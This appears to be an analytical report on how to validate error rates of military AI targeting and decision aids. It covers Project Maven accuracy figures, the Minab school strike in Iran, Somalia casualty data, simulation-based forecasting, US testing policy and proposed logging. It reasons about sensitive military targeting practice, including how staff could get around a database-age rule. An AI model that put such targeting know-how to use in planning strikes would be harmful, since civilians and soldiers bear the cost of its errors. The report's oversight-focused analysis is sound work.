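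Project Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. There appears to be no newer public figure, and the current software is probably much better.

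The 2024 figures compare people alone with software alone. Soldiers who use Maven could do better than 84% if it finds tanks they would have missed, or worse if they accept its mistakes.

An attack can kill the wrong people even when the AI's detection is correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If Barakat is right, a test of object detection would still have scored Maven as correct, because there was a vehicle on the road.

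### Ukrainian claims about guided drones

The best-known Ukrainian figure measures how often drones reach their targets. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A pilot typically chooses the target, and the software steers the drone through the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link.

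An improvement of that size is plausible, since losing the link would otherwise end many attacks. But no list of the attacks behind the figures is public, so outsiders can't check whether the figures include drones that failed earlier in flight, or whether pilots used guided and unguided drones against similar targets.

Better guidance doesn't prevent a pilot from choosing the wrong target. Suppose 5% of the chosen targets are friendly or civilian vehicles. If 100 drones hit 15% of their targets, they will hit fewer than one of these vehicles on average. If they hit 75%, they will hit almost four. The share of hits on the wrong vehicles is 5% in both cases, so if an army launched fewer of the better drones to destroy the same number of enemy vehicles, the expected number of mistaken hits would stay the same.

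### How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

The most fully documented failure in a campaign that used AI targeting aids came from a mistake in the data. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most accounts describe two hits, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three. The missiles were Tomahawks, and the United States was the only country in the war known to operate them.

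Reported deaths range from about 150 to 180. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The lower counts are better supported. In April, Minab's prosecutor revised the official toll from 168 to 156. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, lists at least 157 dead, all identified by name, including 123 children.

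The building had once been part of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016, a new fence separated it from the base, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, that tool had no link to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry.

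The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore still labelled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Officers there used it to prepare the strike, reportedly without checking the data against current images.

The military had several chances to catch the error before the strike on the Iranian school. Human reviewers normally check such targets in the last day or two before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Central Command had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site, according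 to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

### Was AI to blame?

In March, US officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed people. They said the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that the United States had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

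Later reports give AI a larger role. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. According to Erfan's summary of the earlier Bloomberg investigation, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't.

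These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and others may then have skipped checks because they assumed Maven would warn them. The experiments with robots and cadets tested whether people follow wrong advice. At Minab, staff may instead have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

How much Maven contributed is still unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day, but the New York Times reported in March that Claude identified points of interest and didn't directly create targets. Neither report establishes whether Maven proposed the school or only processed a target already on the list. Palantir told Bloomberg that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added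 a function to Maven that rechecks intelligence for inconsistencies people have missed.

The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, and it doesn't appear to have released it since. The latest published official finding came in September, when the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The US State Department said it didn't consider the mission's report credible.

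### Why a recognition test would miss this error

Testers who score an aid against a target database use the database as the referent and assume that it is right. If it lists a school as a military building, they will mark an aid correct for calling the school military.

Suppose testers take 1,000 buildings from a database, and 10 of them have become schools or clinics since the last update. One aid repeats the database's labels. Another examines recent images, recognises 8 of the 10 as civilian and agrees with the database about everything else:

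| Aid | Score against the database | Actually correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the old labels | 100% | 99% |
| Examines recent images | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The test ranks the worse aid first, and running it on more buildings from the same database wouldn't help. Just Security warns of a related problem in operations, where a system like Maven can make an old label look freshly analysed.

To find this kind of error, testers need evidence from outside the database, such as recent images or public records. Albergotti notes that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Testers could check a random sample of entries this way, but a small sample might miss many mistakes. If they checked 300 entries and found none out of date, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the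 US and Israeli campaign struck about 13,000 targets in its first month. At a 1% error rate, about 130 of them would have been wrong.

Testers could also plant outdated entries and see whether the aid and its users notice them. This would test Palantir's new function directly, but no results from such a test appear to be public.

### The missing comparison with unaided targeting

The public evidence for supporters' claim that AI targeting improves on earlier practice is mostly about speed and staffing. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems used against Iran largely did what their makers had programmed them to do. But a system can work as programmed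 and still pass on a wrong label, so this doesn't show that the targets were right.

Even an aid that halves the error rate leads to more mistaken strikes if planners use it to attack more than twice as many targets.

To learn whether Maven lowered the error rate in Iran, an analyst would need the error rate for similar targets that staff prepared without Maven, with similar intelligence and checking time. No such rate is public. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map, so this kind of error predates AI targeting, but one case doesn't show how common it was.

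Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely than people to miss the school, because it can search far more images and documents. That is plausible for a system set up to look for contradictions. But Maven was in use and reportedly gave no warning, so AI's potential abilities are poor evidence of how often people using Maven made mistakes.

Somalia provides the closest thing to a comparison. Shabibi reports that the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny relays the Airwars figures for alleged US strikes in the two years before and after:

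| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this increase could be due to chance. Assuming the strikes are independent, the 95% interval for the change is about −4 to +17 percentage points.

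Policy also changed greatly during this period. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes confound estimates of Maven's effect, because they could have raised the harm rate even if Maven alone would have lowered it.

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Suppose Maven contributed to 51 of the 153 later strikes. Two opposite effects would then fit the same total of 31 strikes that harmed civilians:

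| Effect of Maven | Harmful strikes with Maven | Harmful strikes without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly halves the rate | 6 of 51 (12%) | 25 of 102 (25%) |
| Roughly doubles the rate | 16 of 51 (31%) | 15 of 102 (15%) |

Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The same figures also provide no good evidence that it increased harm per strike.

### What independent casualty counts can attribute

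Groups such as Airwars can often establish who died in an attack, where, and when. For Minab, Airwars matched names across dozens of sources, traced family relationships, and looked for independent confirmation of the names Iranian officials had published.

Independent counts can also include deaths that armed forces miss or reject. In February 2020, the US command for Africa acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars counted 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). An approximately accurate simulation could therefore look far too pessimistic if it were checked only against the official number.

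Establishing who carried out a strike in Somalia has become harder as the country has gained new foreign partners, such as Turkey, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. In 2024, Airwars added a category for strikes by unidentified international forces. A count of American errors will miss some if it includes only confirmed American strikes, but will probably include some by other countries if it covers every suspected American strike.

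Outside investigators usually can't tell whether an AI aid suggested the target, what it displayed, or whether the attacker expected civilian deaths and went ahead anyway. They also can't see which targets staff considered and rejected. Civilian death counts can therefore show that a campaign did more harm than its commanders admitted, but they can't establish the error rate of the software used.

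The armed forces alone hold most of the missing data, and the US military may now be collecting less of it. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff and scrapped a records database. The military still acknowledges some large errors. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) describes an official report on attacks in Yemen in 2025. But *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military still hasn't accounted for dozens of that year's victims.

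### A medical aid tested on combat casualties

Military medicine shows that researchers can test a decision aid against combat records when those records follow each case to its outcome. When a wound cuts off the blood supply to a leg, surgeons must decide whether to try to save the leg or amputate. Zane Perkins and colleagues built a model, published in 2020, that uses ten facts about the patient and the injury to estimate the chance that restoring the blood supply will fail.

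The model was developed using medical knowledge and 508 cases from US military trauma records, then tested on 51 cases from the equivalent British records. Surgeons had amputated because of dead tissue in about 12% of the American cases and 20% of the British ones.

The researchers measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, using the probability that it would give a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who lost a leg for this reason than to one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The model scored 0.95 on the American cases, compared with 0.74 for an older injury score, and 0.97 on the British cases.

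This is good evidence that the ranking carries over from one army's patients to another's, although the British group included only about ten amputations. A high score doesn't show that 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% will lose the leg. The study also tested the model alone, so it can't show whether surgeons who use it make better decisions.

The test was possible because the records linked each patient's injury to what later happened to the leg. Researchers could count both the legs that the model wrongly predicted would be lost and those it wrongly predicted would survive. The records also included patients with good outcomes, so the researchers could calculate error rates. Medical records aren't perfect for this purpose, since early amputation leaves no evidence of whether the leg could have been saved.

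That gap is much larger in targeting records. Soldiers who hold fire may never learn whether the person they spared was an enemy. Bombing a building can destroy the evidence of what was inside, and the attackers may be the only people who know why they chose the building.

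## What evidence would justify relying on a simulated error rate?

The best evidence would be a successful prediction. Analysts would stop changing the simulation, record its forecast for an exercise or deployment, and see whether the result fell within limits set beforehand. An army could reasonably rely on a simulation that passed this test, at least for similar fighting. No AI decision aid appears to have passed such a test in public, and no official rule appears to require a comparison with combat data.

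### Eight steps and one example

Suppose an army is deciding whether to give an AI aid to its infantry battalions. It simulates 400 unit-days without the aid and 400 with it. The simulated battalions have 40 friendly-fire incidents without the aid (0.10 per unit-day) and 20 with it (0.05). The army could check these figures as follows:

1. State the use and the tolerable error. The army will issue the aid for conventional ground war only if it expects fewer than 0.10 incidents per unit-day with it. It also limits the share of enemies missed, because an aid that discouraged all firing would pass the first test.
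2. Choose the referent. The army picks the three British campaigns that Syms analysed, where the rate without an AI aid ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. The developers must not have used those campaigns to tune the simulation.
3. Match the denominators and the definition of an incident. The British counts include only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded. Analysts therefore estimate which simulated incidents soldiers would have noticed, and the 40 and 20 are the counts after that correction.
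4. Run the simulation without the aid and compare it with history. The rate of 0.10 fits, but so would 0.08 or 0.20. Analysts should also compare the causes. Command errors are common in the British catalogue, so a simulation in which they hardly ever mattered would have matched the rate for the wrong reasons.
5. Freeze the model. The army saves the exact versions of the simulation, the scenarios and the aid, and gives a copy to someone outside the programme.
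6. Predict the result of the first deployment. A lottery decides which battalions get the aid, and each group will fight for 60 unit-days. At a rate of 0.05, battalions with the aid would average three incidents. Analysts write down that seven or more will count against the forecast, because chance would produce that many only about 3% of the time. They also predict that the aid will halve the rate.
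7. Compare. Battalions with the aid have 8 incidents and the others have 12. The forecast of 0.05 was too low, but the rate without the aid was also twice the simulated one, so harder fighting may explain much of the miss. Battalions with the aid had two-thirds as many incidents as the others. With so few incidents, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.27 to 1.63, so the aid may have halved the rate, done nothing or made it worse.
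8. Update the estimate. If developers now adjust the simulation to match this deployment, they will need another one to test it.

The army could use an exercise instead of a deployment in steps 6 and 7, but this would only test whether the simulation predicts error rates in exercises, which may differ from those in war.

### How wide should the forecast be?

The army forecast a rate of 0.05 by assuming that the next war would resemble the simulated one. A more cautious forecast would apply the aid's relative effect to the historical rates. If the aid halves the rate, the historical range of 0.07 to 0.23 gives a forecast of 0.035 to 0.115.

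The simulation doesn't establish the relative effect that precisely, however. With 40 and 20 incidents, chance alone gives the ratio a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.86. The effect could also differ between simulation and war, for example because frightened soldiers ignore the aid. Allowing for a further error of up to a factor of two widens the forecast again:

| What the army assumes | Rate with the aid ÷ rate without it | Incidents per unit-day with the aid |
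| --- | --- | --- |
| The aid exactly halves the rate | 0.5 | 0.035 to 0.115 |
| Chance affected the simulated result | 0.29 to 0.86 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| The effect may also differ in war | 0.21 to 1.20 | 0.01 to 0.28 |

The last two ranges are outer limits, because they combine the extremes of the historical rates with the extremes of the ratio.

Eight incidents in 60 unit-days is a rate of 0.13, slightly above the first range. The result is still consistent with that range, because a true rate of 0.115 would produce eight or more incidents about 39% of the time by chance. The width of the last range reflects the uncertainty, but a deployment of this size can hardly test it, because almost any result would fit a range that runs from an average of one incident to 17.

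Even the widest range may be too narrow, because it depends on the next war's rate without the aid falling between those of three past campaigns. If all rankings of the four rates are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the next war's rate will be higher or lower than all three.

No calculation of this kind covers a deception that nobody has tried, an outdated target database or a software update that changes how the aid behaves. The army can't use its simulated runs to estimate the probability of such events, so it has to watch for them and limit where it uses the aid.

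### Combining simulation, trials and combat

Bayesian updating is a method for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. For a rate like this one, the simplest version adds up the incidents and unit-days from every source, but counts less realistic sources at a discount:

estimated rate = (w × simulated incidents + v × trial incidents + combat incidents) ÷ (w × simulated unit-days + v × trial unit-days + combat unit-days)

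The weights w and v run from 0 (ignore the source) to 1 (treat it as combat data). Statisticians call this kind of discounted starting estimate a power prior.

Suppose the army also held a live exercise in which battalions with the aid had 4 incidents in 40 unit-days. It counts the exercise at half weight, as 2 incidents in 20 unit-days, and adds the 8 incidents from 60 unit-days of combat. The answer then depends on the weight it gives the simulation:

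| Weight of the simulation | Incidents counted | Unit-days counted | Estimated rate with the aid | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30 | 480 | 0.063 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| 40% | 18 | 240 | 0.075 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| 10% | 12 | 120 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.16 |
| 0% | 10 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

At full weight the whole interval is below the army's limit of 0.10, and at zero weight the estimate is above it. The data are the same in every row, so whether the aid passes depends on the discount.

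The discount is best based on the simulation's record of earlier forecasts. Suppose they usually came within a factor of two of the real rate. A count of eight real incidents is about equally uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 16. The simulation should then get no more weight than eight real incidents, or 40% of the 20 it produced. Running it a hundred times longer wouldn't raise that limit, because more runs reduce only the error due to chance. If the simulation has no record of forecasts, analysts have little basis for giving it any weight.

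Analysts should choose how much weight to give the simulation before the deployment, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the weight that gives the answer they want. They can still check after the deployment whether the sources conflict. If the true rate were 0.05, eight or more incidents would occur only about 1% of the time, which is a strong reason not to give this simulation full weight.

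The army can combine estimates of the relative effect too. The simulation gave a ratio of 0.50 and the deployment 0.67. If the army again allows for a factor-of-two difference between simulation and war, the combined estimate is 0.58, with an interval of 0.31 to 1.08. The aid probably helps, but the data don't quite rule out that it does nothing. The relative effect is a fairer test of the aid than the absolute rate because both groups of battalions fought in the same war.

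### What the official rules require

US rules on simulations come closest to requiring a comparison with combat data. But the Pentagon's 2024 manual on simulations for operational testing treats combat as only one possible source of live data, so a programme can follow it without using any data from combat.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against enemies who adapt. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, so the directive may cover a decision aid built into a weapon. It is less clear whether the directive covers a separate planning tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that target-selection software should count as part of a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's defence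 bill for 2027 would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. Senator Ruben Gallego's office says the order is meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

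NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes another bill that would help more with validation by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Incident reports would supply part of the missing record, but not the number of times a weapon worked correctly. The bill's rules concern fully autonomous weapons, so they might not cover decision aids.

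US programmes have to piece together general guidance on AI testing from many documents. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's process for buying software. They found that the process supports frequent updates and AI testing, but that its core guidance is weak or missing on when to retrain a model and how to manage a decline in its performance. This complicates validation because a programme that updates its software every few weeks may replace the version it tested before anyone has enough combat data to judge it.

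Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required safety cases for military systems, and its 2024 policy on dependable AI calls for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI also call for testing within well-defined uses. Neither document appears to require comparison with combat data.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to shrink from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 82 civilians in the earlier report, and the public accounts don't explain the difference.

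Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. A year later, GAO found evidence for the concern about oversight: the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Amy Henninger has directed the office since March 2026.

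GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also discusses whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data. An army must keep its forecasts to be able to compare them with a war years later. The testing office relies on a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. In 2025 the Pentagon ended all of the institute's work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, although GAO's description suggests that at least some support has continued or resumed.

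### Assurance cases: claim less, and set an expiry date

An army may have to decide whether to use an aid long before it has enough combat data. In the meantime, it can use an assurance case to set out what it can justify. Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as claims about the system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims under real conditions. They consider the argument the weak point for agentic AI, because a programme can complete every required test without showing that the results apply in the field.

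In the example, the army could justify claiming that the aid doesn't raise the rate of friendly fire by more than 10% for infantry in conditions like those of the deployment, because the combined interval for the ratio ends at 1.08. It can't justify claiming that the aid halves friendly fire. The weaker claim may be enough if the aid also helps soldiers hit more enemies.

The case should also state when the claim expires, so that the army has to keep renewing its decision to field the aid. The army might retest after any software update, before using the aid in a town, when the enemy adopts a new kind of decoy, or after a year if none of these happens. Richard and colleagues would also make a named person responsible for each remaining uncertainty.

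Monitoring can reveal a serious failure before the expiry date. The army could suspend the aid if battalions using it report 11 or more incidents in a period of 60 unit-days. If the true rate were 0.10, the tolerable limit, chance would trigger a suspension in about 4% of such periods. If a flaw had raised the rate to 0.30, about 97% of periods would trigger one. Ten battalions in combat accumulate 60 unit-days in six days, but the rule works only if soldiers report incidents just as quickly.

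Someone must also have the authority to act on the warning. In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic proposes deciding in advance who can switch off an AI system during a war and how units will carry on without it. Otherwise commanders may hesitate while mistakes continue, or panic and shut down a useful system.

### Agent Network

Agent Network, the US targeting project announced in June 2026, would need a different set of claims. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's AI agents will give commanders options within seconds but won't select or strike targets on their own. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but doesn't appear to have published a tolerable error rate or any test results.

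Friendly-fire incidents per unit-day would be a poor measure for this system. A better one would be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, along with the share of those that commanders approve. Richard and colleagues identify four kinds of narrow claim that testers might be able to support as methods mature. Agent Network could use them like this:

| Kind of claim | Possible claim for Agent Network |
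| --- | --- |
| A bounded mission | It proposes only military vehicles and ships, in one region, from a fixed list of sources |
| Correct steps as well as a correct answer | It checked a recent image of each target before proposing it |
| Limits that the software enforces | It can't propose a building whose database entry is over 30 days old |
| Known variation between runs | Given the same data 100 times, it proposes the same targets at least 95 times |

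A rule on the age of database entries might have prevented an error like the one at the Minab school, where the label was years out of date. But staff could get around the rule by renewing the date without looking at the building. The test of the agent's steps would therefore have to confirm that the agent used new evidence.

These claims don't cover the commander's decision, which is the safeguard the department emphasises most. Richard and colleagues leave human supervision for later research because studying it requires experiments with people. A commander who receives options within seconds may have no practical way to check them, so testers would need to insert wrong options and count how often commanders approve them.

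Monitoring may also be difficult. A defence intelligence official with no direct role in the project said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was describing the many agents that Pentagon offices are building, but Agent Network will face the same problem if its agents multiply.

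Another Pentagon project, Ender's Foundry, might eventually supply the missing comparison. The Department of War describes it as speeding up AI-enabled simulation, with feedback loops between simulation and operations. If developers use operational data to correct a simulation, they will have to hold some of those data back to test it.

### What to record in operations

A later comparison is possible only if armed forces record the right things at the time:

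| Record | Details needed | What analysts can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Sensor data, database entries and their dates, software version, state of the data link | Whether conditions matched the test |
| Recommendation | Label, confidence, alternatives, and when the user saw them | How often the aid was wrong |
| Human decision | Whether the user agreed, how long they took, and what else they knew | Whether people caught the aid's errors |
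| Outcome | What the target was, who established it, and how | Whether firing was a mistake |
| Non-engagements | Objects the user saw and spared, including friends and civilians | The number of chances for error |

Ruzic argues that contracts should require tamper-proof logs of sensor and model inputs so that investigators can work out what went wrong in an accident. But if the army keeps logs only after accidents, analysts will have no record of correct decisions and no way to calculate an error rate.

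Analysts can review a random sample of non-engagements instead of all of them. Suppose an aid labels 50,000 objects in a campaign and soldiers fire on 500 of them, including 10 friends. Analysts examine a random 1,000 of the 49,500 spared objects and find that 900 were friends. They can estimate that soldiers spared about 44,550 friends, with a margin of error of about 2%, and so fired on roughly 1 friend in 4,500. It is harder to establish what each object was, preferably from sources other than the aid's own sensors.

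Units without the aid need recorders as well, or the better-recorded units will appear to make more mistakes. One solution is to run the aid on their equipment with its display off, so analysts can compare what it would have recommended with what the soldiers did. The recorders should also run separately from the aid, so that commanders have no reason to leave them off, as they did with Patriot's recorders in 1991.

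### Secrecy, cost and the price of delay

Armed forces have good reason to keep such logs secret, because an enemy could use them to find the conditions in which an aid fails. But they can be accountable without publishing the logs. An independent office with access to secret data could hold the forecast, compare it with the logs and announce only whether the result fell within the limits. The Pentagon's testing office would be an obvious choice, but it has lost staff to cuts, and GAO raised the question of whether it needs more secure workspace for classified programmes. Current practice is not very reassuring either, since DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its reviews of autonomous weapons.

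There seems to be no public estimate of what this logging would cost. Paying investigators to establish what soldiers fired on or spared would probably cost more than storage. Ruzic concedes that realistic test data are expensive and slow to build but, without giving figures, calls the cost of a testing programme trivial beside typical budget overruns. For scale, Lugo and Davis report a US budget of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI systems in fiscal year 2026.

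The strongest objection is that people will die because of the delay. If an aid halves friendly fire, every battalion that waits for it suffers incidents that the aid would have prevented. An enemy may also be fielding its own aids in the meantime. A requirement for proof from combat before any use in combat would also be impossible to meet.

Staged fielding avoids much of this problem. Suppose an army has ten battalions at war and gives the aid to five of them, chosen by lottery, for 92 days. Each group then provides the 460 unit-days needed for a good chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 0.10 to 0.05 per unit-day. If the aid halves the rate, the five battalions that wait will have about 23 incidents that it would have prevented. If it doubles the rate, waiting will spare them about 46. When the army has only enough aids for five battalions, the other five would have to wait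 even without a lottery.

The evidence an army needs before the first stage should depend on the harm a mistake could do. An aid that only warns a gunner that a friend may be in the sights can make the gunner hold fire on an enemy, but it is unlikely to cause an attack on a friend unless gunners start to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire. If an aid proposes buildings to bomb, one wrong label can lead to the death of a family. In an emergency, an army could justify fielding the warning aid on thin evidence, with recorders running, while holding the targeting aid to a much stricter standard.
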